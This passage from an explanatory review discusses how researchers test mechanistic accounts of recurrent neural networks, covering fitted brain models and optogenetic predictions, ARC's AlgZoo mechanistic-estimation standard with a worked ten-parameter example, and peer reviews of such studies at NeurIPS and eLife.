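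McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the available data. On this view, the unconstrained zebrafish model is a typical result. Better prediction within that range will not show that a model's mechanism is wrong, but disturbing the system may, because it produces data outside the range.

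### Choosing between motion and colour

A network trained on a task rather than on recordings avoids these fitting errors, but it need not use the brain's mechanism. In a 2013 study by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched a patch of moving, coloured dots. On each trial, a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered with an eye movement. The researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and found both motion and colour signals, whichever one the monkey had to use. This counts against a simple account in which an earlier brain area blocks the irrelevant signal.

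Mante and colleagues then trained an RNN on a version of the task. Its population activity resembled the monkeys' in several respects, and its fixed points suggested a mechanism. In each context, the network stored the accumulated evidence along a line attractor. Motion and colour signals both pushed the state away from this line, but only the relevant signal had moved it along the line by the time it relaxed back. The left eigenvector of the slow mode, which they called the selection vector, determined which signals had this lasting effect. The recurrent dynamics changed with context, so a signal could enter the network without affecting the choice.

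The resemblance supports this account but leaves a close rival. Suppose unit 1 stores the evidence, while unit 2 halves at every step. A colour signal adds 0.2 to unit 1 and 5 to unit 2, so it leaves a lasting 0.2 in the stored evidence. There are two simple ways to make the network ignore colour:

- Change the input, so that colour adds 0 to unit 1 instead of 0.2. This alters the input by only 4% of its length.
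- Change the recurrent dynamics, with a weight of −0.02 from unit 2 to unit 1. As unit 2 decays through 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, it removes a total of 0.2 from unit 1.

Colour still has a large effect on unit 2 in both cases. The only difference is a brief deflection of 0.2 in unit 1, which would be hard to find in noisy recordings next to a signal of 5. This helps explain why Soldado-Magraner and colleagues could fit both kinds of mechanism equally well to recordings from a task of this type. Pushing unit 2 directly would distinguish the two mechanisms, because the push would leave a lasting trace in unit 1 only if the recurrent weight had changed. The rank-one networks that Valente and colleagues fitted to the prefrontal recordings do not show which mechanism is at work either.

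Individuals may also solve the same task differently. Marino Pagan and colleagues later trained rats to accumulate evidence about one feature of a series of sounds and ignore another. The rats performed similarly well, but the analysis indicated that they used different combinations of mechanisms. If monkeys vary in the same way, one trained network cannot represent all of them, and averaging their recordings could suggest a mechanism that no individual uses.

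The conclusion also depends on which alternatives a study considers. *Mixed recurrent connectivity in primate prefrontal cortex* estimates how much of the connectivity matches a bump attractor (a network that stores a location as a peak of activity) rather than random connectivity. It acknowledges that another class of network might match the recordings better.

A known-answer test can help calibrate such estimates. *Recurrent circuit dynamics underlie persistent activity in the macaque frontoparietal network* applied the same statistical model to monkey recordings and to simulated bump attractors with different strengths of recurrence. It sampled only 20 simulated neurons over 500 trials to imitate the experiment. Differences in recurrent strength could explain the differences between the two recorded brain areas. But the calibration is valid only if those areas contain something like a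 bump attractor.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Two brain areas that are always active together could be causally related in more than one way. Suppose both areas are active in half of all trials and silent in the rest. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input activates area A in half the trials, and A always activates area B. In a recurrent circuit, each area receives its own independent input in about 29% of trials, and either area always activates the other. At least one input then arrives in half the trials, so an experimenter can't distinguish the circuits by recording whether the areas are active. But if the experimenter silences B, A is still active in 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and in only about 29% in the recurrent one.

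Predicting the effect of a disturbance is a demanding test of a fitted network that was not trained on any disturbed trials. Lueckmann and colleagues note that biological constraints make networks better at predicting the effects of optogenetic interventions, in which experimenters use light to activate or silence chosen types of neuron.

Researchers in Lausanne and Vienna first ran this test on two artificial circuits, one feedforward and one recurrent. Each circuit had two areas of 250 spiking neurons and responded to a stimulus in about half of all trials. The researchers adjusted the circuits so that matching neurons had almost identical average activity. They then fitted two kinds of RNN to recordings of all 500 neurons. One was a standard network with unrestricted connections. The other used simplified spiking neurons and had three constraints on its connections:

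- each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, a rule known as Dale's law
- inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area
- training favours sparse connections between areas

The standard network fitted undisturbed trials better. But when the researchers silenced area B, the standard network responded in every trial, whereas the true response rate did not change in the feedforward circuit and fell by 3 percentage points in the recurrent one. Averaged over activation and silencing in both circuits, the error in the predicted change was 48.5% for the standard network and 7% for the constrained one. For silencing alone, a model that always predicted no change would have been wrong by only 1.5 points on average, so the constrained network's 7% error is less impressive than its improvement over the standard network.

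Removing one feature at a time showed that Dale's law and local inhibition produced most of the improvement. Spiking neurons and sparse connections had no clear benefit. It makes sense that Dale's law and local inhibition matter, because the simulated light acts on particular types of neuron. If a fitted network gives an inhibitory neuron an excitatory connection, or one that reaches another area, stimulating that neuron will have the wrong direct effect.

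The researchers then used existing recordings from 18 mice. In some trials, a mouse felt a whisker move, then had to wait a second for a sound before licking for water. The networks had 1,500 neurons, fitted to 250 recorded neurons from each of six cortical areas. In separate trials, experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the stimulus, the delay or the choice. The researchers silenced the same areas in the fitted networks and compared the change in how often the mice licked with the change in the model.

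The standard network again fitted undisturbed trials better but was significantly worse at predicting the effects of the interventions. The constrained network's average error was 16%. It predicted the effects well for three areas, including the main sensory area for whiskers and the area that controls the tongue and jaw, but underestimated them for the other three. The results support the constraints on cell types more than the details of each fitted network, because silencing a whole area can't test individual connections.

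The predictions were for unseen trials, but the experiments had already taken place, so the researchers could compare several versions of the network with the known results. Publishing one network's predictions before a new experiment would be a stronger test. The researchers have also proposed using a fitted network to choose which neurons to stimulate. In a simulation rather than on a mouse, they selected the 20 neurons predicted to have the largest effect on jaw movement within a tenth of a second, and stimulating them changed the movement as predicted.

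Predicting the effect of disturbing a few neurons requires a model with much more accurate connections than predicting the effect of silencing an area. *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) tests this on a network whose connections are known. A 200-unit network learned a delayed decision task, and other 200-unit networks, called twins, then learned to reproduce the activity of each of its units. The twins matched its activity and behaviour almost perfectly but had very different weights. Disturbing the same pattern of units in the original and a twin made their activity diverge drastically.

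This failure arises because low-dimensional activity leaves many of the weights undetermined, as it does in the uniform and split networks. Unrecorded neurons can't explain it, because each twin learned from every unit. But the twins and the original shared a low-rank part of their connectivity, which drove the activity relevant to the task. Disturbances aligned with this shared part had highly consistent effects. Zhang's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how closely an experimenter would have to align a disturbance with the shared part.

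This result favours stimulating patterns of neurons over single ones when testing a low-rank model in a brain. It also means that many different networks would pass the same test, so passing would be limited evidence for any one of them. Disturbances in other directions would distinguish the networks better, and researchers could include the results in later fits. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) uses interventions in this way, including in recordings from inside the human brain. Stimulation can saturate the electrodes that deliver it, so the method leaves out those channels and infers the effect from the others.

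### What a random network can match

Experimenters can't always intervene, so many studies compare the overall shape of activity in a model and a brain. One common measure is dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which activity varies substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

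Ten equal variances give D = 10, while two variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Recorded populations usually have far fewer dimensions than neurons, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the brain's wiring has a special organisation.

Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested whether random wiring could produce the same result. They calculated the dimensionality of a random-weight network of 800 neurons, each receiving a constant random input, and compared it with recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. Over longer measurement times, the network's dimensionality could be as low as that of the recordings. The two did not match over shorter times, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to details of real neurons that their model omits.

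Short recordings help to explain the match. Activity in the cortex often takes about 100 milliseconds to become largely unrelated to its earlier value, and a reach lasts about a second, so a recording of one reach contains only about ten independent samples. Even if the neurons fluctuated independently of one another, their activity would appear to have only about ten dimensions, however many neurons the researcher recorded.

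The match is not good evidence that motor cortex has random wiring. At these recording lengths, the dimensionality the model can produce varies by only about three, and these values are close to the one predicted for independent neurons. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their theory is least reliable for strong inputs, near the point where the network's spontaneous fluctuations die out. Their better-supported conclusion is that dimensionality reveals little about wiring at current recording lengths.

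This makes low-dimensional activity in both a trained RNN and the brain weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. It also weakens the case for choosing a low-rank model of a brain area just because the recorded activity has few dimensions. Comparisons that depend on which signals the activity carries are less affected. The motion and colour study, for example, compared how the population responded to each signal in each context, which is much more specific than the number of dimensions. Tests of interventions don't depend on dimensionality.

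Zhao and colleagues suggest measurements that could reveal more about the wiring. As the input to a random network gets stronger, the dimensionality of its fluctuations over long recordings should first rise by about half and then fall. They also propose comparing the directions of these fluctuations under two different inputs. In a random network, the directions can differ considerably even when the average responses are similar. Researchers could make the same measurements in a trained RNN and a brain, and check whether both differ from the random network in the same way.

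## Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights

Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, whereas most of a brain's connections are unknown, so they can try to work out from the weights alone how often the network performs its task correctly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, treats this as the standard for a complete explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* defines an explanation as a *mechanistic estimate*, a figure for the network's loss or accuracy deduced from its structure. The more usual test, silencing the parts identified in an explanation, does not show how much of the network's performance remains unexplained.

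### Deduction instead of sampling

People usually measure accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. This assumes that untried inputs will give similar results, an assumption not allowed in a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network with n-bit inputs whose average output should be 0 by a rough argument, but which outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would give only 100/2ⁿ, because the analyst has learned about 100 inputs and knows no reason why the others should behave the same way. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimate can rise to 1 once someone supplies it.

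ARC wants such estimates because sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, but seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

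A mechanistic estimate can also be poor. For a network that chooses between ten positions, an estimate of 10% accuracy counts as mechanistic even though it requires no analysis. ARC therefore uses two tests of an estimate's quality.

### Error against compute

One test compares the estimate with sampling. The average of n random runs has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the variance between runs. For an accuracy p, V is p(1 − p). ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well in the same computing time. If that time allows 1/ε² runs, the requirement is

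(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² V

The method receives the network's weights and an explanation, which can be about as long as the weights. As stated, the principle allows the explanation to contain the answer. ARC prevents this by dividing the input into two parts, c and x, and requiring the method to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation can't list the answers for every c.

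An explanation doesn't have to account for coincidences. Suppose only ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits. We can then compute the exact average output by trying all 1,024 settings, whereas random sampling needs about 10,000 runs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

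### Surprise accounting

An estimate can match sampling without amounting to full understanding. To judge how fully an explanation accounts for a network's performance, ARC uses surprise accounting, which Hilton discussed in a 2024 post. An outcome with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry 10 bits. An explanation's total surprise is the surprise of whatever the analyst found while building it, plus any surprise that remains in the network's performance.

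For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 for all 256 settings of eight input bits. This is 256 bits of surprise to someone who expects each output to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they notice that the output has the form "P or not P", the only remaining surprise is that the circuit has this form, which may be a few bits.

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training makes a network unusual, so a full explanation should contain no more coincidences than training introduced.

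### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has two ReLU units, with two input weights, four recurrent weights, four output weights and no biases. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its task is to output the position of the second-largest number, which for two numbers is the smaller one. It makes a mistake on about one pair in 13,000.

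ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake. Its units end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, they hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and compensating in its outgoing weights changes nothing, so we can set the input weights to +1 and −1. If x₀ is positive, the units finish with

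u = ReLU(x₁ − a x₀)

v = ReLU(c x₀ − x₁)

where a and c come from the recurrent weights, with a at most 1 and c at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is Δ = Qv − Pu, where P and Q are positive. Δ should be negative if x₁ is larger and positive if x₀ is larger. There are three cases:

| Value of x₁ | Units on | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above c x₀ | u | −P(x₁ − a x₀) | Always correct |
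| Between a x₀ and c x₀ | Both | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Correct except near x₁ = x₀ |
| Below a x₀ | v | Q(c x₀ − x₁) | Always correct |

If x₀ is negative, the same three cases arise with the other two recurrent weights. This makes six regions, and Δ is a linear function of the inputs in each. Mistakes are possible only in the two middle regions. There, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so Δ changes sign along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. The network makes a mistake only if the inputs fall between this line and the line x₁ = x₀, which requires them to have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%.

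The angle between the two lines is 1/4,096 of a radian. The lines form one wedge for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, which together span 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this total angle divided by the full circle of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

This calculation takes a handful of operations. A random sample of 13,000 pairs would contain one mistake on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none, so sampling needs tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy as well. The argument also applies to other inputs. For example, if the two numbers always differ by at least 1%, the network should never be wrong.

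For surprise accounting, ARC lists the facts about the weights that the argument relies on:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

A yes-or-no check adds one bit. Near-equality adds 11 bits per region because two unrelated numbers have about a 1 in 2¹¹ chance of agreeing this closely. The performance adds almost no bits because the calculation is essentially exact.

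The count may be slightly too high, because the four checks on the outer regions follow from the earlier checks on the recurrent weights. In each outer region only one unit is on, and the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one recurrent weight. In the last row of the table of cases, for example, the ratio is c. Leaving out these four checks would reduce the total to about 36 bits.

A more important uncertainty is how much optimisation went into selecting the network, which is the number that the total has to match. ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly" matches it, because training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal, but ARC doesn't measure the optimisation independently. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but ten 32-bit weights take up 320 bits, so this limit does little to confirm the match.

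### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four units and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC did not consider checking every linear region adequate here, and used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of computing, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, though with less confidence. The analysis also led to a handcrafted network with 99.99% accuracy.

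The largest of the three has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Over ten steps, its units could in principle be on or off in 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of these never occur, but checking those that do could still cost far more bits than the weights contain. ARC therefore looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state, and found approximate ones in five neurons:

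| Neuron | What it holds after each input |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest input before the latest one, or 0 if all were negative |
| 4 | How far the latest input exceeds neuron 2's value, or 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest input falls short of the largest so far |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the second most recent input |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the third most recent input |

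The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest input so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. With inputs of 3, 1 and 5, they hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2.

Neurons 6 and 1 compute maxima that leave out one input. Such a maximum is useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number does not change it. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 units, so the trained network, with 16, can't be a copy of it.

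This result is substantial by the standards of earlier sections because it identifies what several neurons compute, derives this from their weights, and produces a working design. ARC still calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't adequately estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that the analysis doesn't cover, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handcrafted network. The analysis also ignores its approximation error, which grows as the neurons' functions become more complicated.

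Such errors can become serious in work on *compact proofs*, which use an understanding of a network to prove a bound on its accuracy. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2024), exploiting more structure did not always give a better bound. In one example, applying the approximation recursively gave about 97 for a quantity whose exact value is about 1.8.

### Attempts at the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A sample of 100 sequences gives a typical error of about 2.1 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Because these copies have different accuracies, repeating the original network's known figure of 95.3% would fail.

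Two readers posted partial analyses in the comments. One modelled four neurons (1, 6, 7 and 8) as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest inputs so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The model fitted the neurons' activity with an R² of 0.992. The reader said they could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

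The other reader, Martin Keane, found that silencing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy. In Keane's account, the hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the state indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. For each pair of positions, Keane worked out which units are on at each step, so the rest of the run can be treated as a single linear map and analysed with standard methods.

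Keane also found that the network makes no mistakes if every input except the largest two is set to zero. This simplifies the analysis but removes the errors that an estimate has to predict. An estimate based only on the two-number case would be 100%, which is 4.7 points too high, the same as the typical error from sampling just 20 sequences. Another commenter thought Keane was getting close, but pointed out that the correlations would have to be deduced from the weights instead of observed.

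In late 2026, the list of posts on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) website includes no solution. ARC's later results mostly concern random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them. ARC also has a method for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks without recurrence, and launched a contest to improve on it. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants can use the weights, sampling or both.

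Success with random MLPs may not carry over to the RNNs in *AlgZoo*. ARC expects even random RNNs to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which lets complicated structure arise by chance. Trained networks also have structure that an explanation must identify. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

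### Complete or partial understanding

*AlgZoo* contributes to a debate between "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at full understanding, and a "pragmatic" approach. ARC argues that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Because language models can easily perform *AlgZoo*'s tasks, ARC considers fully understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the matching sampling principle could also give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to practical value.

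The standard's main advantage is that it exposes what an explanation leaves out. Torre and colleagues, for example, showed that silencing six kick neurons stops a network from switching between outputs. To meet ARC's standard, they would also have to deduce from the weights how closely the network's output matches that of the hidden Markov model. That would require explaining how noise builds up in the other neurons, which they didn't have to do for the silencing test.

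An explanation can be useful before it is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues improved their Sokoban network by editing its weights, though they could not interpret all of its channels. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about short explanations suggest that full understanding may be the wrong goal for networks that store a lot of knowledge about the world. ARC accepts that partial success could have practical benefits, particularly for estimating the probability of rare events.

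Another objection is that a network's accuracy can be predicted without understanding how the network works. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites work by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of each layer's weights, without running the networks on any data. Such a predictor relies on patterns across many networks and doesn't reveal how any of them works. ARC's standard excludes such predictors because they assume that a new network will resemble those already measured. However, this exclusion depends on the word "mechanistic", for which ARC has no clear definition.

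Even a successful mechanistic estimate might not help a person understand the network. ARC expects that explanations will often be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm will use them rather than a person. It therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. Such an estimate could be enough for someone who needs to know how often a network will fail, but it would be of little use to a neuroscientist looking for a hypothesis to test in an animal.

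Difficulty with a 432-parameter network also may not mean that larger networks are harder still. The handcrafted design needs 22 units to keep its ten maxima separate. The trained network has only 16, so it may have to combine functions that a larger network could keep apart. One could test this by training networks of 16, 22 and 64 units on the same task and checking how many of their neurons match the handcrafted design.

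## How reviewers have judged such claims

ARC counts an explanation as complete only if it predicts a network's accuracy from the weights. Conference and journal reviewers hold most researchers who publish on recurrent networks to a looser standard. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has published its reviews of three studies from earlier sections: the study of sentiment networks (2019), the universality study that compared thousands of networks (2019), and the study in which researchers distilled a network for a mouse task to two units (2020). NeurIPS reviewers write a report and give a score, the researchers send a short rebuttal, and the reviewers can then change their scores.

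### A gap called "not bad"

All three reviewers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' sentiment study liked it. Reviewer 2 judged its quality good because it covered "multiple data sets, multiple models, multiple measures of the dynamics". Reviewer 1 gave it 8 out of 10 for originality, 7 for quality, 5 for clarity and 8 for significance. Reviewer 1 also approved of the paper's restraint, which included caveats that a line attractor might not explain the phrase "not bad" and that networks trained on other tasks might work differently. Reviewer 1 found the writing a little hard to read, while Reviewer 2 found it very clear.

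The time constants and the errors of the linear approximation varied from point to point along the line attractor, and the speed of drift probably did too. Reviewer 3 suggested using this variation to test whether evidence accumulates faster on stretches of the line where the state drifts faster. The answer would connect a measured property of the flow to how the network handles words.

Reviewer 3 also noticed that the paper mentioned pairs of words but never analysed them, and asked to see at least what the dynamics do with "not bad". Two smaller comments were just as relevant. One was that the bag-of-words classifier is sometimes at least as accurate as the trained networks. The other was a question about whether "no input" to a network that reads text means zero, the average neutral word, or the average of all words.

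After the rebuttal, Reviewer 3 wrote that the researchers had answered these concerns and raised the score to 8. But *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* did not explain the mechanism for "not bad" until the following year, so NeurIPS had accepted the 2019 paper with a known gap in its account. The gap was substantial, because on Yelp reviews modifier effects can account for most of the GRU's advantage over a bag of words.

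### One network or four

*Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (2020), by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, describes a network that had to work out which side a stimulus was on and, over many trials, which side stimuli were currently appearing on more often. The first weakness Reviewer 2 listed was the lack of any statistics, because the whole paper seemed to rest on a single trained network.

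Schaeffer and colleagues replied that they had examined networks of 25, 100, 150 and 250 units and that their main results held in all of them, though they had not compared the networks statistically. Reviewer 2 noted that they still didn't plan to do any statistics and urged them to add some to the final version. The reviewer nevertheless raised the score from 7 to 8, explaining that most of the other concerns had been about missing details, which the researchers had promised to supply.

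Four networks would not have been enough to settle the question. Even if four networks are drawn at random from a single population and all have the same mechanism, that result is compatible with exceptions in up to 53% of networks. These four also differed in size, which can change the mechanism. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences* (2024) reports on GRUs trained to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. GRUs with 48 or 64 units separated the tokens at different positions by the magnitude of the activity instead of its direction, and this was the only solution found at those sizes. Those with 128, 512 or 1,024 units stored each position in its own linear subspace.

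Testing one network at each of several sizes could reveal a change like this, but determining whether the size or the starting weights caused it would require testing several networks at each size.

Reviewer 3 of the mouse study found the two-unit network the most interesting part of the paper, but asked how its parameters related to the time scales and connectivity of the original network. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two networks' time scales and the eigenvalues of their Jacobians. This was a real test, because a mismatch would have counted against the small network. It was also a limited one, because networks with the same eigenvalues can respond differently to the same intervention. The uniform and split memory networks from an earlier section, for example, have the same eigenvalues at every stored value, but silencing the same units affects them differently. None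 of the reviewers suggested pushing the large network's state along the patterns that correspond to the two units, which would have tested the small network's mechanism directly.

The other two reviewers raised few objections to the evidence. Reviewer 1 considered the work very high quality and kept a score of 7. This reviewer's one major reservation was whether the work belonged at NeurIPS or in a neuroscience journal. Reviewer 4 found the claims "quite easy to agree with" but asked for the code, more detail on training, and a comparison with existing distillation methods. The researchers made their code public and agreed to provide the information, and Reviewer 4 raised their score, which the published review does not include.

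In the meta-review, which sums up the case for a decision, a senior reviewer called Schaeffer and colleagues' paper solid and clearly worth accepting. The reviewer also asked whether the same techniques would work on a network trained for many tasks or for a difficult one, such as controlling a simulated rodent's body. That question applies to most of the networks in this literature.

### Agreement that says little

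The universality study used 2,880 networks for each task, so the complaint about a single network did not apply. Its reviewers instead asked whether the agreement among those networks was meaningful. Reviewer 2 thought that each task might have only one possible solution strategy, so the shared arrangement of fixed points "could be somewhat trivial", and asked whether the pattern would hold for different tasks.

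Reviewer 1 similarly argued that, in the task of adding up one of two inputs, the graphs of fixed points will probably match whatever the networks have learned, because of how the task is built, if every network has exactly one fixed point for each condition. For the sine-wave task, Reviewer 1 said the important object is the cycle the state travels along, which a graph of fixed points leaves out. In the rebuttal, Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed that their sine-wave networks always had one fixed point per input. They also agreed to discuss the limitation that their method can only compare networks with equal numbers of fixed points.

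Reviewer 1 also objected that much of the evidence was visual. The study plotted each network as a dot, with similar networks close together, and left readers to judge the clusters by eye. Reviewer 1 called this "very weak support" for one of the claims and asked for a number summarising the similarity and for the networks' accuracy on their tasks.

Reviewer 1 also asked, in effect, what would happen if a gated network started from the weights of a trained vanilla RNN and training continued, which is possible because a vanilla RNN is a special case of a gated one. If the weights did not change, the differences between architectures would reflect which solutions training tends to reach, since both architectures can implement the same solution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues answered that they suspected the weights would not change, because the vanilla solution already performs the task perfectly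 well. That is a reasonable guess, but running the experiment would have provided better evidence.

Reviewer 1 raised the score to 8 because the rebuttal had addressed some of these concerns. Reviewer 2 accepted the researchers' defence of their geometric measure. Reviewer 3 had no objections and praised the work as a kind of systematic investigation that the field badly needed. The meta-reviewer congratulated Maheswaranathan and colleagues and asked them to take the feedback into account, but did not weigh the objections.

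Reviewer 2 asked whether other tasks would break the pattern. Turner and colleagues later answered that question by finding several solutions to a single task. The agreement in the universality study therefore depended at least partly on which tasks the researchers had chosen.

### eLife's two scales

A NeurIPS score combines everything a reviewer thinks about a paper. The life-sciences journal eLife rates a study's significance and the strength of its evidence separately. It no longer accepts or rejects papers after review, and instead publishes the reviews together with a short assessment that uses these terms:

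| Scale | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Landmark | Profound implications and, probably, widespread influence |
| | Fundamental | Substantially advances major research questions |
| | Important | Implications beyond a single subfield |
| | Valuable | Implications for a subfield |
| | Useful | Focused importance and scope |
| Strength of evidence | Exceptional | Sets new standards for a field |
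| | Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art |
| | Convincing | In line with the current state of the art |
| | Solid | Broadly supports the claims, with only minor weaknesses |
| | Incomplete | Supports the main claims only partially |
| | Inadequate | Does not support the main claims |

On the strength scale, "solid" and the terms below it describe how well the evidence supports the study's own claims, while "convincing" and the terms above it describe how the methods compare with the field's normal practice. If most researchers in a field test one network, a study of five could be more rigorous than the state of the art and still provide too little evidence for a claim about all trained networks.

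eLife applied these terms to Sourmpis and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, the study from Lausanne and Vienna that used fitted RNNs to predict the effects of silencing brain areas. Its assessment calls the study "important" and the evidence "compelling". The reviewing editor was Srdjan Ostojic, one of the researchers who developed LINT. Reviewer 1 praised the case that biological constraints help a network generalise to disturbed conditions, and wrote after the revision that the researchers had addressed every concern.

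The high rating makes sense for that claim because a network could easily have failed the test, and the standard network did. But "compelling" describes the evidence that constraints improve prediction, and doesn't mean that the fitted networks contain the mouse's mechanism.

Readers may also misunderstand eLife's terms. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in those terms from 0% to 100%. Only 20% ranked the five significance terms in the intended order. Random ordering would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the terms do convey information. For the strength terms, 15% got the order right, compared with 67% for an alternative vocabulary, according to preLights' *Finding the right words to evaluate research*. People most often misplaced significance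 terms from the middle of the scale, including "important", the term that Sourmpis and colleagues received.

The brevity of assessments is also a problem for papers that make claims at several levels. In its *Review Process*, eLife tells reviewers to summarise the significance and the strength of evidence in one or two sentences that a non-expert can follow. Reviewers can still rate parts of a study separately, as in a sample assessment that describes a new method as highly compelling but the theoretical analysis as incomplete.

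That kind of split would suit *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. NeurIPS accepted it in 2025, but acceptance applies to the paper as a whole. By eLife's definitions, one might call the evidence for noise-driven orbits solid, because the orbits appeared in all six networks examined. The evidence that kick neurons cause the switching in such networks in general would be incomplete, because Torre and colleagues silenced those neurons in only one network.

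### What the reviewers asked for

The three NeurIPS papers have ten published reviews between them. Most of the requests concern presentation:

| Request | Reviewers who made it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Clearer presentation, or missing details | 8 |
| More discussion of earlier work | 4 |
| Statistics, error bars or a summary measure | 3 |
| A reason to think the result could have been different | 2 |
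| A link between levels of description | 2 |
| An intervention on the trained network | 0 |
| A test of the method on a network with a known mechanism | 0 |

It's reasonable for reviewers to start with unclear writing, since it's easy to notice and can hide weak evidence. But the two zeros are striking, because causal language was common in these papers and no reviewer asked the researchers to silence a unit, perturb the state or edit a weight. The sentiment study's follow-up and the tests of low-rank stand-ins show that such experiments were feasible on networks of this size.

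The reviewers also did not ask whether the analysis would find the right mechanism in a network whose mechanism was already known. They may have regarded Sussillo and Barak's method for locating fixed points as established, since it was six years old by then, although such a search can miss fixed points or find irrelevant ones.

Reviewers also seldom asked what the researchers had predicted before seeing their results. A paper normally presents an account that already fits all its results, so a reader can't tell which results might have contradicted it. Rebuttals sometimes record a prediction. When five-way ratings came up, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replied that they expected a network choosing between five levels of sentiment to use a single line attractor again, this time curved, with a different stretch for each rating. They were still running the experiment, so readers can compare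 the prediction with what such networks turned out to do.

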